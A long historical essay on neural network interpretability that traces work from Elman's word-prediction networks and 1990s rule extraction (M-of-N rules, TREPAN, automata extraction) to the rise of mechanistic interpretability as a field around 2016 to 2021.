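The damage experiments show that NETtalk's knowledge was spread over many weights, but they don't show what any part of the network did. To learn that, an experimenter has to damage a chosen part and record which sounds the network then gets wrong. Even that may reveal little if no single unit is essential and the experimenter removes only one at a time.

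### Elman's word-prediction networks

Jeffrey Elman, who studied language at the University of California, San Diego, wanted a network that could take earlier parts of a sentence into account. His design adds context units, which hold a copy of the hidden units' activity from the previous step. The hidden units receive this copy along with the current word, and the network predicts the next word.

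In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained a network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, which he generated from a vocabulary of 29 words. As in Hinton's network, each word had its own input unit, so the input contained no hint about which words were nouns or verbs. The network could not predict the next word exactly, since many words can follow "woman", but it learned which ones were likely.

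Elman averaged the activity of the 150 hidden units for each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns. It divided the verbs by whether they took an object, and the nouns into living and non-living things, with further groups such as humans, animals and food. He then replaced "man" in the test sentences with "zog", a word the network had never received, and did no further training. The average for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, so the surrounding words were enough to put a new word in the right group.

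Averaging over all of a word's occurrences discards word order, which the context units are meant to preserve. In a second study, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman followed the hidden units through one sentence at a time. The sentences included relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where the network must predict "feed" rather than "feeds" to match "boys", although "Mary" is closer to the verb.

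The second network had 70 hidden units, so its state at each moment in a sentence was a point in 70-dimensional space. Elman used principal component analysis to choose which views of this space to draw. The method finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. If two units always rise and fall together, a single component describes both. Each component can combine all 70 units, so it may reveal a pattern that nobody would find by looking at the units one by one.

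Elman compared "boy hears boy" with "boys hear boy". After the first word, the two sentences had different positions along the second component, so that component carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Other plots separated verbs that need an object from those that don't. To show how the network tracked clauses nested inside other clauses, he plotted the first component against the eleventh. The eleventh captures only a small part of the spread, so even a small distinction can be useful. But anyone who checks enough components will probably find one that matches something by chance.

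### Pruning by relevance

One way to try to make large networks easier to understand was to make them smaller. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky proposed a method for this in a 1988 conference paper, *Skeletonization*. They wanted networks to generalize better, and also to understand a network's behaviour in terms of a minimal set of rules.

They defined the relevance of a unit as

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

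Their procedure trained a network to a set standard, removed the least relevant unit, trained it again and repeated. In one example, a network with four on-off inputs had to turn its output on if the first two inputs were on, or if all four were off. One hidden unit learned the first case (the rule) and another learned the second (the exception). Without the rule unit, the network would be wrong on four of the 16 possible inputs, and without the exception unit on only one. The rule unit received the higher relevance score.

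Removing each unit in turn and recalculating the error would be slow in a large network, so Mozer and Smolensky used an approximation. They imagined a dial on each unit, set to 1 when the unit was fully connected and 0 when it was absent. Backpropagation can compute, for all the units at once, how quickly the error changes as each dial starts to turn down from 1. This only estimates the effect of removing a unit, because the error may change little at first and much more as the dial nears 0.

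As with the duplicate temperature readings, two units that do the same job can both look irrelevant. Removing one unit at a time and recalculating relevance avoids losing both, because the remaining unit then becomes highly relevant. Hinton had noted that shrinking the weights, which makes weight diagrams easier to read, sometimes creates such pairs, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight. Shrinking the weights can therefore make ablation results harder to interpret.

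### Weighing the evidence from clusters

A cluster tree shows that the hidden units carry information that distinguishes the groups, but not that the network uses it. Elman could have tested his claim about singular and plural subjects by shifting the hidden units' activity along the second component halfway through a sentence and checking whether the predicted verb changed from "hears" to "hear", but he did not report doing so.

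Some of the grouping may not come from training. In 2004 Peter Tiňo and colleagues showed that networks of Elman's type with small random weights group sequences by their most recent items before any training. Part of NETtalk's grouping of vowels by letter may also have been present before training. All the pairings that involve the letter a share the same middle input, so even an untrained network would respond to them in somewhat similar ways. Clustering the network's activity before training as well as after would test this. Shared letters don't explain why consonants grouped by sound, so that finding is stronger evidence of learning.

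The researchers also knew which groups to expect. Elman had sorted his words into classes to generate the sentences, and Hinton had built the two matching families himself. A person who knows the right answer can easily recognize it in a diagram and pass over whatever doesn't fit. In Elman's earlier work with David Zipser, *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, some of the networks' hidden units corresponded to vowels and consonants, while others responded to "novel and nonstandard features".

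This worry applies less to the symmetry network, whose design surprised the people who trained it. A proposed explanation of its 17 numbers can also be tested much more strictly, by checking whether it gives the right output for all 64 rows, whereas a cluster tree can look convincing even if many of its branches make no sense.

### Whether a trained network is a theory

The psychologist Michael McCloskey thought that even a very successful network might explain nothing. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), he imagined a sealed box that reads words aloud much as people do, has trouble with the same words and makes similar errors when damaged. He argued that nobody would accept the box as a theory of reading, because it doesn't explain how people read, and that opening it to find a trained network would help surprisingly little. The network's builder could describe its units, learning rule and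 training words, but could not say which regularities it had learned or how it combined them to pronounce a word.

McCloskey's main example was a network that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland had trained on about 2,900 one-syllable English words. It matched many experimental results on how quickly people read words aloud. Seidenberg and McClelland concluded that people don't need separate systems for regular words such as "mint" and exceptions such as "pint", because one set of weights can handle both. McCloskey replied that this conclusion was too general to explain the network's performance in detail. No one could tell which parts of the design mattered either, so it was unclear what the theory claimed.

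He did not want people to stop building networks. He compared networks with the animals that biologists study to learn about humans. An experimenter can control everything a network learns from, damage the network and examine the results, which is impossible with a person. But studying an animal helps only if someone eventually works out how the animal functions.

Seidenberg answered in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that the explanation lay in general principles about learning and how networks represent information, and that an individual network was a tool for working out what those principles imply. He thought the principles could explain the facts about reading, not merely describe them, because nobody had invented the principles to fit those facts.

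Other connectionists responded with experiments. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice had damaged a network that linked written words to meanings, and found that it confused words that looked alike as well as words with related meanings, as some patients with brain damage do. David Plaut and Shallice then varied the network's design and training to see which features were necessary. After most of these changes, the damaged network still made both kinds of error, as long as it settled into stable patterns of activity that stood for meanings. This partly meets McCloskey's demand to know which features of a design matter.

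Critics found that the reading network was much worse than people at pronouncing invented words such as "nust". In 1996 Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson trained new networks with a better way of coding letters and sounds, and these did about as well as people. The original coding had therefore caused the failure, which didn't rule out the idea of a single system. McCloskey had been right that the first network's builders couldn't tell which features were essential, but they and others later found out.

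None of these replies explains how one particular trained network works, which is what McCloskey found missing from the box. The symmetry detector meets his standard, because a person who understands its cancelling weights could explain how to recognize a symmetric row without using the network, which nobody could have done for the reading network's task.

### The first mechanistic interpretability study?

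Mueller and colleagues say that the 1986 backpropagation paper inspected every activation and weight, and labelled the rule that each neuron and weight encoded. This is true of the symmetry detector but considerably exaggerated for the family-tree network, which had 30 hidden units and 576 weights, not counting biases. The paper shows 144 of those weights and gives definite labels to three units.

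Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also did not intervene on the networks, as Barez and colleagues require of mechanistic work. This hardly matters for the symmetry detector, because the effect of any change can be worked out from its weights. It matters more for the family-tree network, where a unit whose weights follow the generations might contribute little to the answers. Hinton's shrinking of unhelpful weights makes this less likely, but it doesn't show how the answers would change if the unit were removed.

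Some researchers of this period were already intervening on their networks. Sejnowski and Rosenberg altered weights in 1987, and Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance by what happens when it is removed. Mueller and colleagues, however, write that researchers had not yet taken up methods based on intervention because their networks were simple enough to understand directly, and they mention Mozer and Smolensky's work only as a way of making networks small enough to read. That work has at least as good a claim as the 1986 paper to be an ancestor of modern interpretability, because Mozer and Smolensky examined what each unit did for the network's performance, not just what it responded to.

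## Experiments in turning networks into rules

A person can interpret a network with 17 weights, but not one like NETtalk, which had 18,629. From 1988 on, computer scientists wrote programs for rule extraction, which turns a trained network into if-then rules or a decision tree that imitates it. By the mid-1990s the field had its own survey and a workshop at the NIPS conference, and *The truth is in there* (1997) describes a "proliferation of techniques". In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado found 81 distinct methods for networks without feedback connections.

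Researchers had high hopes for extracting rules from networks. One early program, by Stephen Gallant, produced rules from a network for medical diagnosis. Baron (1994) reported in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that doctors found the rules reasonable, though many were irrelevant. Setiono and Liu (1995) argued in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* that people regarded networks as black boxes only because they lacked a proper technique, and that with extracted rules "the network can be understood". Unlike most people who had labelled hidden units, researchers who extracted rules measured how well their explanations matched the network.

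### How to judge a set of rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the criteria that most later surveys have used. Four of them concern the quality of the rules:

- Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules get right.
- Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is right.
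- Consistency is whether rules extracted after different training runs classify new cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules. Researchers usually measure it by the number of rules and of conditions in each.

The survey also sorted methods by how much they use the network's internal workings. A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them. A pedagogical method uses only the network's answers. An eclectic method uses information from inside the network to write rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

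Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. If a network gets 90 cases out of 100 right, rules that get 95 right must disagree with it on at least five. Those rules do the task better than the network, but they can't describe it perfectly.

### Why one unit can need thousands of rules

Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, give an example with five on-off inputs and one output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The output is on when the weights of the inputs that are on, plus the bias, total more than zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the other inputs are, so the output is on. If input 5 were on, the total could fall to −3, so the rule needs all three conditions. The output is also on when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on, and when 1 and 3 are on and 5 is off. These three rules cover every case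 in which the output is on.

A program could find such rules by trying them all. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so n inputs give 3ⁿ candidates, or about 3.5 billion for twenty inputs. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether "on" or "off" could help, which leaves 2ⁿ candidates, or about a million for twenty inputs. Early programs shortened the search further by limiting the number of conditions in a rule, or by trying only combinations that occurred in the training data.

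A fast search for rules doesn't help if there are too many rules to read. Suppose a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and turns on when at least 10 of them are on. Each minimal rule then names ten inputs, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten from 20. The description needs all of these rules, because when exactly ten inputs are on, only the rule naming those ten applies. A person reading one rule a second would need more than two days to finish. Describing when the unit is off instead would still take 167,960 rules.

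Yet "at least 10 of these 20" describes the unit completely. Plain if-then rules suit networks badly because they can't express a count, while units most naturally add up evidence from many inputs.

### M-of-N rules

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin had noticed counting patterns of this kind in the long lists of rules that other methods produced. Their paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a method for finding these patterns directly. In its example, a unit has seven inputs, A to G, and turns on when their weighted total exceeds 10.9.

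1. Group the connections with similar weights. Here A, C and F have weights near 6.1, and the other four have weights near 1.1.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove any group that never affects whether the unit comes on. One large weight plus all four small ones gives only 10.5, while two large ones alone give 12.2, so the small weights can go. In less tidy cases, the program removes groups that no training example needs.
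4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the biases, so that units treated as simply on or off still give good answers.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold. Here the unit comes on if 6.1 times the number of A, C and F that are on exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify where possible. The result is "2 of {A, C, F}".

The method depends on weights that fall into clear groups, which backpropagation doesn't usually produce. Towell and Shavlik therefore built their networks from rules. They translated what biologists already believed about a task into connections and weights, so that most hidden units started with a name and a meaning, and then trained the network to correct errors in those beliefs. They found that training didn't change the meanings much. They acknowledged that the method's assumptions would fail for a network that started from random weights.

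They tested the method on two DNA tasks. One was to recognize promoters, the stretches where a cell begins to copy a gene, and the other was to find the boundaries where the cell cuts pieces out of the copy. The biologists' rules classified only 50% of the examples correctly in the first task and 61% in the second. The rules extracted from the trained networks were about as accurate on new examples as the networks themselves, and significantly more accurate than rules found by searching for plain if-then conditions.

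For promoters, the method reduced about 3,000 connections to nine rules. Four of the nine were still weighted sums, one with seven terms, and Towell and Shavlik admitted that the set was "somewhat murky". Still, the nine rules showed that the trained network had learned to ignore a biological requirement in the original rules, that the DNA around a promoter have a certain conformation, or shape. A program that revised the original rules without a network also dropped this requirement, which suggests that the data didn't support it.

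In earlier tests, the rules had been more accurate than the networks on both tasks. Towell and Shavlik attributed this to less overfitting after weights were averaged and removed. That is plausible, but those changes also mean that the rules described a simplified version of the network. Towell and Shavlik reported the rules' accuracy but not their fidelity to the original networks, so it is unknown how much the two differed.

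### Validity intervals

Sebastian Thrun of the University of Bonn wanted a method for ordinary networks, where a meaningful property may be spread over many hidden units. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, tests a proposed rule by looking for a contradiction:

1. Give every unit an interval of possible outputs. Narrow the input intervals to fit the rule's conditions, and set the final output to the opposite of the rule's conclusion.
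2. Work forward through the network, calculating which outputs are possible for each unit given the intervals before it.
3. Work backward, ruling out values that would push a later unit outside its interval.
4. Repeat until nothing changes. If an interval becomes empty, no input can meet the conditions and break the conclusion, so the rule is proved.

The backward step made the method stronger than Gallant's earlier version, which only worked forward. For example, raising the output unit's bias in the nine-number exclusive-or network from −0.5 to 0.5 turns the output on for all four pairs of inputs, with totals of 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. A forward calculation can't prove this because it treats the hidden units as independent. It therefore allows for the AND unit being on while the OR unit is off, which would give a total of −0.5.

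If the output is off, we can work backward to find that the AND unit must be on and the OR unit off. The AND unit is on only if both inputs are on, and the OR unit is off only if both inputs are off. No inputs meet both conditions, so the output is always on.

A rule proved this way holds for every input that meets its conditions, including untested ones, so its fidelity is 100% wherever it applies. Neither M-of-N rules nor decision trees offer this guarantee. According to Craven and Shavlik, however, the method can fail to confirm a true general rule and accept only narrower ones, because the calculation still treats hidden units in the same layer as independent in some respects. Thrun applied the method to a robot-arm network with continuous inputs. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, an online overview of the field, Duch describes the resulting rules as numerous and too specific,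 and doubts that the method was much used.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Mark Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The program learns a decision tree from a network's outputs, without examining its hidden units. In a decision tree, each answer to a question leads to another question or to a final classification.

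1. Run the network on the training examples and replace the true answers with the network's. The program now learns to predict the network.
2. Make up extra cases by drawing a value for each input from the range seen in the training data, and run the network on these too.
3. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates cases with different answers, then try to extend it into a counting question, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.
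4. For each branch, make up new cases that fit the answers so far.
5. Next, expand the branch that could do most to raise fidelity. The program multiplies the share of cases reaching a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 40% of cases and 5% disagreement scores 0.02, and one with 10% of cases and 40% disagreement scores 0.04, so the smaller branch comes first.
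6. Stop expanding a branch when nearly all its cases very probably have the same answer. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

The made-up cases solve a problem with ordinary tree learning. If a program splits 303 patients into two groups, and keeps splitting every group in two until it has done four rounds, each group has 19 patients on average, too few to choose the next question well. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases for every question. But because it drew the value of each input separately, it could combine values that never occur together in a real patient. It could then use questions to match the network on cases that would never arise.

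Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease (303 patients), recognize promoters (468 examples), find the parts of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and identify the party of members of Congress from their votes (435 members). They removed the vote on physicians' fees from the last task to make it harder.

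| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | about 83% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on the promoter task could have been due to chance. They were also short, averaging about 9 to 12 questions. For protein coding, TREPAN's trees had 10 questions containing 36 conditions, compared with 155 questions in C4.5's.

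Craven and Shavlik did not report the last column, but it can be calculated from their other figures. In a yes-or-no task, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. For promoters, they disagree on 14.3% of cases and the network is 3 points more accurate, so the network alone is right on 8.65% and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, including the 5.65% where the tree alone is right. Both are therefore wrong on the remaining 3.75%, which means the tree repeats 40% of the network's errors.

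This matters to anyone who reads the tree to find faults in the network, as the pneumonia team would have wanted to. A doctor or biologist studying such a tree would see no sign of most of the network's mistakes, despite the tree's 85.7% fidelity. A good network is right most of the time, so a tree can reach high fidelity just by being right most of the time too.

The claim that the trees are readable is also less well supported than the other results. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted questions and conditions instead of testing whether people could use the trees. In later experiments TREPAN's trees were often more accurate but longer. TREPAN's promoter trees contained 105.5 conditions on average, against 7.0 for C4.5, and were only 2.4 points more accurate. Craven and Shavlik describe the sizes as roughly comparable in general, which is hard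 to reconcile with the promoter result. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven went on to extract trees from networks that pronounced English and controlled lifts.

### A proof that the shortest rules are hard to find

In 1996 Mostefa Golea proved that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case. A program that could always do this quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

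If they are right, no program can find the shortest exact rules for every network in a reasonable time. A program may still find them for many of the networks people train, or find rules that are slightly too long or slightly wrong. TREPAN stops at 15 questions instead of seeking exact rules, so the theorem doesn't limit it. The theorem also doesn't apply to every kind of explanation, because it concerns rules written in a particular form.

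The smallest set of if-then rules for the unit with 20 inputs is easy to find, but it is useless because it contains 184,756 rules, too many for a person to read. Faster computers wouldn't solve this problem, though they could help when the search itself is difficult.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Tickle, Andrews and colleagues reported in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most rule extraction still dealt with networks without feedback. Networks such as Elman's, which carry hidden activity from one step to the next, need a different kind of description. Several groups tried describing them as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that move from one state to another as they read each symbol.

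Lee Giles and his colleagues trained networks to judge strings of 0s and 1s. One task was to accept only strings without three 0s in a row, which an automaton can do with four states. Three states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two, and the fourth records that the string has already broken the rule.

To extract such a machine from a network, the team divided each hidden unit's range of activity into equal intervals, starting with two. For a network with three hidden units, two intervals per unit make eight boxes. They ran strings through the network and recorded which box its activity was in after each symbol, which box it moved to next, and whether the network would accept the string at that point. Each box the network visited became a state. If the resulting machine misjudged any training strings, they used more intervals. A standard procedure then merged states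 that could be combined without changing the machine's answers.

Some of the automata classified new strings more accurately than the networks they were extracted from. Christian Omlin and Giles later recommended choosing the automaton produced by the coarsest division of the network's state space that fitted the training strings. As with Towell and Shavlik's rules, an automaton that outperforms its network is useful in practice but isn't an exact description of it.

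In 1997 Steve Lawrence and colleagues tried the same approach on currency markets. Their networks predicted whether an exchange rate would rise or fall the next day and were right 53.4% of the time, and the automata extracted from them were right 53.1%. Craven and Shavlik present this as a small loss of accuracy, but the similar scores are poor evidence of fidelity, meaning that the automata make the same predictions as the networks, because two unrelated predictors with those scores would agree on about half of all days.

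### Kolen's objection

John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the automata extracted from networks might be illusions. A network's hidden activity varies continuously, and the observer divides it into boxes, each treated as one state. A simple automaton may therefore reflect how the observer drew the boxes.

The number of states in a machine extracted from a process can depend on how finely the observer divides the values. For example, suppose a process starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at every step doubles it and drops any whole part. An observer who records only whether the number is in the lower or upper half gets a machine with two states. Using quarters gives four states, and using eighths gives eight. All these machines are finite and orderly, but the process itself has no natural set of states.

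Small differences also grow. Starting from 0.30, the numbers are 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. Starting from 0.31, they are 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. An observer who records only whether each number is above or below one half would put both starting points in the same state and see no difference until the sixth step. A recurrent network can behave this way too, and a machine extracted from short strings may then fail on longer ones.

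Giles's procedure was open to this objection because it kept changing the boxes until the machine gave the right answers on the training strings. An observer who knows what machine to expect and can redraw the boxes has a fair chance of finding that machine.

The objection applies to some networks more than others. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state task reliably despite small amounts of noise, its activity must fall into separate regions that correspond to the states of an automaton. An experimenter can check whether an extracted automaton has captured these states by testing it on strings much longer than any used to extract it, or by moving the network's hidden activity from one supposed state to another and seeing whether the network then accepts the strings that the automaton predicts.

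### Imitation and mechanism

A set of rules can match every output of a network without describing how the network works. TREPAN uses only a network's outputs, so it can't distinguish between the two exclusive-or networks from the opening section, whose hidden units do different jobs. A tree with 100% fidelity to one would also have 100% fidelity to the other.

A tree like this can still be useful. It predicts what the network will do, which is often what a user needs, and it can help the user choose which inputs to check for a misleading pattern. Duch recommends using a good black box to train a readable model whenever the user needs rules. The heart-disease tree grown this way was right on 81.8% of patients, against 71.0% for the tree learned directly from the data. A hospital that didn't care about the network could use that tree on its own, and it would no longer matter how closely the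 tree matched the network.

Decompositional rules come closer to describing a mechanism. Applied to the exclusive-or networks, a decompositional method would produce different rules for the different hidden units. But the method has to assume that each unit is either on or off and has its own meaning. Towell and Shavlik's networks mostly met these conditions because the two had designed them to. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the right explanation of an ordinary network might instead describe patterns across groups of units, a point similar to the warning in the 1986 chapter on parity.

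Even a rule that names a hidden unit is only a hypothesis about the network until someone tests it by changing the network. Towell and Shavlik's rules classify a DNA sequence as a promoter only if it contains two particular patterns, each with its own hidden unit. If the network works this way, silencing either unit should make it reject nearly every promoter. Fidelity can't replace this test because it measures only how often the rules agree with the intact network.

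### Why the work lost prominence

The usual explanation is that networks outgrew the methods, and there is much truth in it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most methods were for networks with no more than three hidden layers. When a program combines the rules for separate units across layers, the number of rules multiplies, and some recent methods that do this take exponentially longer as networks get deeper. The inputs also changed. A doctor can make sense of a rule about a patient's age, but even a short rule about the brightness of one pixel in a photograph means almost nothing.

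The timing doesn't entirely fit, however, because the number of new methods fell after the 1990s, well before the very large networks that followed AlexNet. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that declining interest in neural networks may have caused the drop. If so, work on rule extraction first shrank because fewer people had networks to explain, and the networks that its methods couldn't handle came later.

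New methods have appeared recently as interest in explanation has revived. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree on a network's probabilities instead of its final answers. *Single Tree Approximation*, part of an online handbook on explaining AI systems, covers several methods based on TREPAN, including one that produces more compact trees and one that imitates a group of networks with a single tree. Other programs, such as LIME, fit a simple model only to cases close to the one a user asks about.

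El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that pedagogical methods suit deep networks best, because they use only the network's outputs and work with networks of any size or design. However, these methods describe what a network does but don't explain how. The methods that tried to explain hidden units have transferred much less well to deep networks.

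## How interpretability became a separate research field

Before neural networks returned in the 1980s, programmers expected to build programs that could explain their output. Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a recommendation, the doctor could type HOW to see which rules had led to it. This took little extra programming because the displayed rules were the ones that produced the answer.

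The explanations had gaps, though. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, pointed out that it had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display the rule but couldn't explain it, because nobody had entered the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

Unlike the expert system MYCIN, a trained network had no rules that could be quoted to explain its output. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that without "some form of explanation capability" trained networks might never reach their full potential. Rule extraction was largely an attempt to add that capability.

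### Rule extraction at the builders' conferences

In the 1990s, the people who explained networks and the people who built them went to the same meetings. Towell and Shavlik presented a paper with "interpretation" in its title at NIPS in 1991, and Thrun presented his method there in 1994. The message *Papers on Rule-Extraction from trained ANN* (May 1996) offered recent work to everyone on Connectionists, a mailing list for network researchers of all kinds. That December, NIPS included a workshop on rule extraction.

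By 2000 some people doubted that reading a network's rules belonged to connectionism. *Summary of panel discussion at IJCNN'2000* (Roy, 2000) records a debate among nine researchers at a neural network conference in Como, Italy. Roy, who had posed the question, argued that connectionist theory lets a network receive inputs and give outputs but does not provide for an outside procedure that reads its weights. Roy was thinking of the brain, and of whether rule extraction could describe how people come to state the rules they follow. The objection is strange for an engineer, since anyone with a copy of a network can read its weights.

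Noel Sharkey replied that people can ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules, so there was little reason to think that the brain reads rules from its own connections. His laboratory extracted rules from trained networks because they could serve as crude specifications for physical systems, such as engines, that are very hard to specify. Alessandro Sperduti warned that even when a network has learned something that rules could express, it may not store it in a form that is easy to read. Lee Giles, who had extracted automata from networks, expected rules to become more important in the new century.

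### The years after 2000

Giles was wrong about the next decade, when few new extraction methods appeared. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence". They found one work each in 2004, 2005 and 2006, and then none until 2017. Michael van Lent and colleagues used the phrase in 2004 for a military training game in which simulated soldiers could explain their actions. Their work did not involve interpreting trained networks.

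A search for one phrase misses some of the work done in these years. In 2009, for example, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues computed the images that most strongly activated particular hidden units. People who did such work had no common name for it and no regular meeting.

Some researchers who looked inside networks still did so to build better ones. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to display what the layers of AlexNet responded to, and in the pictures they found faults in its first two layers. They changed the design of those layers, and the error fell.

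### Law, defence money and workshops

In April 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. It entitles people who are subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Its non-binding preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation", and that computer scientists should see this as an opportunity. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi soon replied that the binding text contains no such right.

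In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A lender therefore could not meet this requirement by handing over its network's weights. It also would not have to explain how the hidden units produced the decision, since the ruling requires something closer to the reasons American lenders have given since the 1970s.

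The much wider use of trained networks by 2016 helps explain why interpretability became a separate research field around then. Legal pressure alone is a poor explanation, because an EU directive of 1995 had already given people access to the "logic involved" in automated decisions, and no comparable field formed around it.

The American government began funding this research at about the same time. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme in August 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The agency wanted systems that soldiers and analysts could understand well enough to know when to trust them, without losing accuracy, so teams had to test their explanations on users. The programme made explanation a research goal with its own budget, though it mostly aimed to justify outputs to the people who relied on them.

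Researchers who worked on explanation also began to meet regularly. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning in 2016, where Goodman and Flaxman presented their paper. At the same workshop, Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. NIPS held a workshop on interpretable machine learning that December, twenty years after its workshop on rule extraction.

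Around 2016, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, began publishing close studies of linguistic structure in networks, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Many of them had trouble finding an audience. In 2018 they got a separate meeting, the BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

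### The coinage of "mechanistic interpretability"

The field's best-known name, "mechanistic interpretability", came from research on images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used it publicly in a series of articles about circuits that began in March 2020 in the online journal *Distill*. The opening article aimed to explain the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

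Olah later confirmed that he wanted to set this work apart from saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. At the time, most people in machine learning took interpretability to mean little besides saliency maps, and researchers had begun to doubt that the maps were reliable. Machine learning research was still largely about images. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers in the ICML 2020 proceedings cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

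In 2021 several of the researchers behind the circuits articles, by then at the new company Anthropic, turned to language models. They compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, in which a programmer reconstructs readable code from machine instructions. Workshops still describe the field in similar words. The name "mechanistic interpretability" had distinguished the earlier work from saliency maps, but it did not clearly distinguish the new work from that of language researchers, who already studied the insides of networks and sometimes altered them to see what changed.

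### A community with its own forums and funders

Many of the people who took up Olah's programme came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they often joined because of arguments that language models might endanger humanity and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. From 2021, MATS, a training scheme for AI safety research, became a main way into the field. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants, and student societies at elite universities held discussions on the subject.

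Until mid-2023, the newcomers published mostly on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They also talked in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because a better understanding of networks might help companies build dangerous ones sooner.

This last argument has no counterpart in the 1990s. Towell and Shavlik hoped people would use what they found in networks, and a biologist who read their rules might learn something about DNA. The newcomers wanted to understand networks partly to control them, and some feared that the same knowledge would make the problem worse.

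### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the community grew, "mechanistic interpretability" came to mean several things. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network that account for at least part of the step from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a network's internals, including its weights and activity.
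- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever the community that formed around Olah's programme produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The table applies these meanings to three older works and one recent one. Induction heads are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help repeat what followed it.

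| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky's relevance scores | arguably | yes | no | yes |
| Elman's cluster trees | no | yes | no | yes |
| TREPAN's decision trees | no | no | no | yes |
| Induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Elman described the activity of hidden units without intervening on it, so his trees meet only the broad technical definition. TREPAN doesn't use the network's internals at all. Some researchers would make the narrow technical definition stricter by requiring an unbroken causal account from input to output. The account of induction heads would then fail, since it doesn't explain how the model recognizes that a sequence is repeating.

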